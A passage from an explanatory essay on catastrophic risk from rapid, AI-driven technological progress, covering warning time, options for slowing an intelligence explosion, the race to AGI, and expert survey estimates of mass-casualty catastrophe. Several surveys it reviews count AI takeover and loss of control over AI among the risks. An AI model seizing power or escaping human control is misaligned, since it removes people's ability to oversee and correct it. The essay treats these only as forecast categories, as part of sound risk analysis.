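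A warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. Shovelain and Turchin fear that if the number of dangerous actors grows too quickly, many smaller catastrophes could happen at once and add up to a global one. The worked comparison illustrates the same problem if governments need five years to respond to a warning. On the slow path, one new dangerous invention arrives in that time, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe. On the fast path, ten arrive, and the chance that people mishandle at least one is about 18%.

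Some dangers also give people no chance to learn from a smaller disaster first. A laboratory leak that kills a thousand people might prompt better rules, but a disarming nuclear strike has no small-scale version, and the only warnings are likely to be false alarms and crises that end peacefully. People also don't always agree on what a disaster has taught them. Rees and Pinker could not settle their bet because nobody had established whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

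### Whether slowing down is possible

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to slow an intelligence explosion. The leading country could build a long lead and use part of it to proceed more cautiously. Governments could require safety tests before companies release new models, though without an international agreement this might only help countries with no such rule. Or developers could start earlier by improving AI methods now, leaving fewer easy gains to make all at once later. This would lower the peak speed but leave less time to prepare before the explosion began.

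Gan points out that slowing down prolongs exposure to state risk, because existing dangers continue during a pause even though it prevents new dangerous steps. Kreps's argument that AGI should arrive early, to shorten the murky and dangerous period before it, is also about state risk. Gan's model concerns loss of control over AI rather than weapons, but in both cases extra time helps only if people use it to develop protections. Nobody knows how much protection a year of safety research would provide.

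Rivals limit how long a delay can last. According to Gan, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A year might be enough to test a new model thoroughly, but not to put lamps in millions of buildings.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, firms race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Mergers, limits on resources or binding commitments could help in some circumstances. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the race between states to the belief that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends deterring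 conflict and making the AI industry more resilient, without disrupting American progress. If governments stopped believing that the first to reach AGI would gain such an advantage, they would have less reason to hurry, even without a treaty.

It may be easier to change which technologies arrive first than to slow everything down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed applies only when all technologies accelerate together, and they accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce the danger from pandemics more than any change in overall speed. In the worked comparison, preventing five of the twenty dangerous inventions would cut the fast path's risk from 34% to 27%. Preparing well enough to halve the chance of mishandling each of the twenty would cut it to 19%, almost as low as on the slow path.

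## How likely a catastrophe is judged to be

Nobody seems to have asked a large panel of experts how likely people are to kill more than a tenth of humanity with technologies that AI helped to invent. Researchers have asked about catastrophes caused by AI, including AI takeover. They have also asked about nuclear war and engineered pathogens, usually without saying how fast technology would advance. In some surveys an event counts as a catastrophe if it costs enough money, even if nobody dies. The answers range from 0.01% to 70%, and much of that range comes from differences between the questions.

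### A panel of AI experts in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was asked the question closest to the one considered here. The panel consists of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and its ninth round of questions ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that panel members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

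The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe in two hypothetical futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe in the slow future at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, and in the rapid future at 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years.

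Under rapid progress, the estimated risk of catastrophe averages about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. Under slow progress, it averages about 0.02% a year until 2030, 0.05% until 2050, and 0.02% after that. So the experts expect rapid progress to bring the danger forward as well as increase it. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk, but disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

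The median expert also put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. This figure is an upper limit on that expert's estimate of the risk from destabilising technologies, because it covers everything from AI takeover to natural plagues. The estimated share due to AI was about two thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. But experts disagreed about what to count as AI-related. Some argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others treated the older dangers as separate.

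The survey is therefore consistent with a wide range of estimates of the danger from destabilising technologies. If half of the 10% AI-related risk is AI takeover, and the 5% unrelated to AI consists entirely of wars and plagues made possible by new technology, the danger is 10%. If nine tenths of the AI-related risk is takeover, and only a fifth of the non-AI risk involves new technology, it is 2%. The 5% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from subtracting one median from another, and the two may come from different people.

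These forecasts are all conditional, and the likelihood of the rapid scenario is disputed. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, reported in 2025 that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A reader objected that this misdescribed the answers, because the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality, and a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If the figures are treated as probabilities anyway, and the risk in the remaining 49% of cases is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 is about 4% to 8%.

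The panel's highest figures are for a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, but the public only 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They thought deliberate use of AI as a weapon was a less likely cause. The threshold for a global catastrophe is 830 million deaths, about 17 million times as many as 50, so the 62% is almost no help in estimating that risk.

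### Weapons and cyberattacks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked separately about people using AI to do harm. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. For each of 24 risks, the experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

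One of the 24 risks was the use of AI for cyberattacks, developing or using weapons, and mass harm. On average, the experts gave a 21% chance that it would reach the catastrophic level within five years if governments and organisations added no new safeguards (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%). With pragmatic and cost-effective safeguards, their average estimate was 12%.

Those numbers are much higher than the AI panel's 1% by 2030, but they use a much lower threshold. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Five years at that rate would total about $105 billion, though AI is responsible for only part of it. The experts also gave AI-generated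 false information a 12.8% chance of reaching the catastrophic level. False information seems unlikely to kill a million people by 2030, so some experts probably had financial or political damage in mind.

A generous reading is that the whole 21% refers to deaths. If the chance of an event is inversely proportional to the square root of its death toll, raising the toll from 1 million to 830 million divides the chance by about 29, from 21% to 0.7% over five years. This is between the AI panel's 0.08% for slow progress and 1% for rapid progress. The two groups' views may therefore be much closer than their headline figures.

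Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their 24 figures into a chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because the risks are probably correlated. Some risks also overlap, so an AI that helped to make a biological weapon could be counted under weapons or under "dangerous capabilities", which had its own figure of 21.5%.

### Nuclear war

The best recent forecasts of nuclear war come from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), for which 110 experts and 41 superforecasters typically spent nine hours on two surveys. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median superforecaster gave 1%, and the median member of the American public 10%.

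These forecasts aren't conditional on a technology explosion, but one result is directly relevant to it. The researchers asked how various events would change the risk of nuclear war. One event was that submarines carrying nuclear missiles became easier to detect, which is the best-known technical threat to second-strike capability. This did not change the median forecast. The respondents may have agreed with Fearon that leaders would not gamble on a disarming strike, or they may have pictured a modest improvement in sonar instead of a breakthrough that exposed a whole fleet.

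Their estimates depended much more on political events. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. Together, the two Taiwan estimates imply that about half of the total risk lies in futures where China invades.

### Earlier estimates

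Before these surveys, the largest exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts argued in teams for several months. They too estimated the chance that more than 10% of humanity would die within a five-year period, in this case by 2100. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones. Asked separately about all causes combined, the median superforecaster gave 9.05%. Experts on AI gave 12% for AI, almost six times the superforecasters' figure, and experts on nuclear weapons gave 8% for nuclear weapons, twice as high as the superforecasters.

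The superforecasters' answers for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens combine to about 4.8%. This is the closest of the older figures to an estimate for destabilising technologies. But most of it concerns weapons that already exist, and the superforecasters expected AI to advance slowly when they answered.

The philosopher Toby Ord had published much higher figures in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six, including 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pathogens and 0.1% from nuclear war. Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a permanent tyranny could count even if it killed nobody, but a plague that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors recovered. His figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times the superforecasters' estimate, which was a 0.01% chance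 of extinction by 2100. The somewhat different definitions and dates can hardly explain a gap that large.

In the large 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with no date specified. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These answers are mostly about AI takeover and can't be converted into a forecast of mass killing by people.

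### The figures side by side

Forecasts with different end dates are easier to compare as yearly risks. If the chance of a catastrophe over *T* years is *P*, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

About 74 years remain until 2100, so a 10% chance of catastrophe by then is about 0.14% a year. Experts in the 2025 biorisk study put the risk of an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, which adds up to 1 − 0.997^74, or about 20%, by 2100. That is twice the AI experts' figure for rapid AI progress, but the two aren't directly comparable because the biorisk study's death threshold was 8,300 times lower.

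| Source | Event | By | Condition | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | AI-related, over 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | Slow AI progress | 2% | 0.03% |
| Same | Same | 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 10% | 0.14% |
| Same | Any cause, over 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 15% | 0.22% |
| Same | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% | 3.9% |
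| Saeri and colleagues, experts | Weapons and cyberattacks: over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | No new safeguards | 21% | 4.6% |
| Same | Same | 2030 | Pragmatic safeguards | 12% | 2.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million | 2045 | None | 5% | 0.24% |
| Same, superforecasters | Same | 2045 | None | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | Nuclear weapons, over 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | None | 8% | 0.11% |
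| Same, superforecasters | Same | 2100 | None | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | AI, over 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | None | 12% | 0.16% |
| Same, superforecasters | Same | 2100 | None | 2.13% | 0.03% |
| Same, superforecasters | Engineered pathogens, over 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | None | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Engineered pathogens, existential catastrophe | 2120 | None | 3.3% | 0.03% |
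| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | AI, extinction or permanent loss of power | No date | None | 5% | – |

The forecasts of an event that kills over 10% of humanity all fall between 0.01% and 0.22% a year. This twentyfold range is far narrower than the range in the probability column. The yearly figures are based on a steady risk, which the AI panel did not expect, so they are more useful for comparing forecasts than for predicting the risk in any particular year.

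### How far to trust the figures

People find it hard to distinguish one small probability from another. Nuclear weapons must be at least as likely to kill 10 million people as to kill a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million. Yet superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, while the superforecasters Williams and colleagues questioned two years later gave only a 1% chance that they would kill 10 million people by 2045. The samples differed, and the tournament took place in the first months of the war in Ukraine, but a threshold about 80 times lower should still have produced a clearly higher estimate.

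In Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 survey, experts gave a 30% chance that nuclear wars would kill at least 1 million people by 2100, and a 10% chance that they would kill at least 1 billion. Under the square-root rule, the thousandfold increase in deaths should have lowered the second estimate to about 1%. The experts may have thought that almost any nuclear war would escalate, which is reasonable and would be grounds for not applying the rule mechanically to nuclear weapons. Or they may have failed to lower their estimate enough.

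The Forecasting Research Institute's staff wrote in the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that they were surprised by how much the format of a question also changed the public's answers. The choice of average can make a large difference too. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was three times the median because a minority gave very high answers.

People who worry about a danger are more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it. Saeri and colleagues recruited some of their experts through a public self-nomination form, and of the 826 people they invited directly, only 20% completed the survey. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

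The audience for a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an extreme case. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could track, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50% before the talk, ten times the AI researchers' median, and about 70% afterwards. Kestin and Soares had asked the audience to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised the answers further. Selection can also lower estimates, since people who think AI may kill everyone might avoid a career in building it.

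**Underestimating AI.** Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that the tournament's superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and its experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

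The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed less than a thirtieth of what either group had predicted. These errors are consistent with software advancing faster than heavy equipment, but two technologies are too few to prove a pattern. In biology, AI matched virologists on a written test sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped novices in a laboratory less than they expected.

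Correcting for the speed of AI progress would raise both groups' estimates but leave them far apart. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, participants estimated the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. Superforecasters said 1% and experts said 6%. Without that assumption, their estimates for extinction caused by AI were 0.225% and 2%. The experts' figure was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. Most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do rather than how soon it will arrive.

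Debate has not settled how likely a catastrophe is. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The group concerned about AI put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Forecasts of catastrophe have a poor record. In a 2005 survey for the American senator Richard Lugar, 79 security experts estimated the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Their median estimate was 20%, and no attack occurred. That alone is weak evidence that the estimate was too high, because a 20% chance means no attack four times out of five. The longer record is better evidence. A 20% chance over ten years is equivalent to 2.2% a year, and if the risk had been that high ever since Nagasaki, the chance of 81 years without another nuclear attack would have been only about 16%.

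The most famous failure is the biologist Paul Ehrlich's bet with the economist Julian Simon that natural resources would become more expensive. They became cheaper, and Simon won easily. But Bet On It's *Truth Serum* recalls that in 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a long list of new bets, and Simon refused them all because he said they did not really concern human well-being. A record of bets covers only the questions on which both sides were willing to risk money. Ehrlich's mistake about metal prices is also weak evidence about the danger of engineered viruses.

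Forecasters have no record of long-range accuracy, and their results so far give no reason to prefer the optimists or the pessimists. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 38 tournament questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the present trend. People's accuracy on these questions also had almost no relation to how much danger they saw by 2100.

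The tournament's organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3% instead of 12%. But that group was only five people, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting other participants' answers carries over to predicting events as far off as 2100.

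Waiting for evidence to settle how likely a catastrophe is would take too long. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of global catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.02%. Each year without a catastrophe slightly favours the second forecast, but it would take nearly 1,700 such years to favour it by 20 to 1. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training reach very different conclusions about AI risk from the same data. They recommend that governments plan as defence ministries do, by preparing for plausible and serious scenarios without first agreeing on their probability.

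### How the bet between Rees and Pinker ended

Rees and Pinker tried to make a testable forecast by betting on whether bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties. The terms, which Ostertag quotes, said that casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment. But Rees and Pinker did not specify how to establish whether an outbreak was an accident, so the bet remained unresolved after Covid-19.

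According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had said that Covid-19 more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Ridley, who believes that it did, checked the list in December 2024. None of the agencies had said so, and he expected none to, mostly because they had avoided taking any position.

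The rule therefore favoured Pinker, even though he no longer thought he had been right. He told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%, and Rees also thought a leak had become more likely. In a letter to The Spectator, *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker (2024) wrote that "my winning the bet does not resolve the scientific question" and explained that a bet needs a fixed criterion and deadline, while a scientist should keep weighing new evidence.

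It remained unresolved. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the 27 original members of a World Health Organization advisory group described their report, which they had completed in June 2025 after nearly three and a half years. The report concluded that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supported an animal origin, the opposite of what Rees and Pinker had come to believe. If AI played a part in a future war or epidemic, investigators might find it just as hard to agree on whether AI had caused it, and forecasters could still be arguing about who was right long after everyone knew the death toll.
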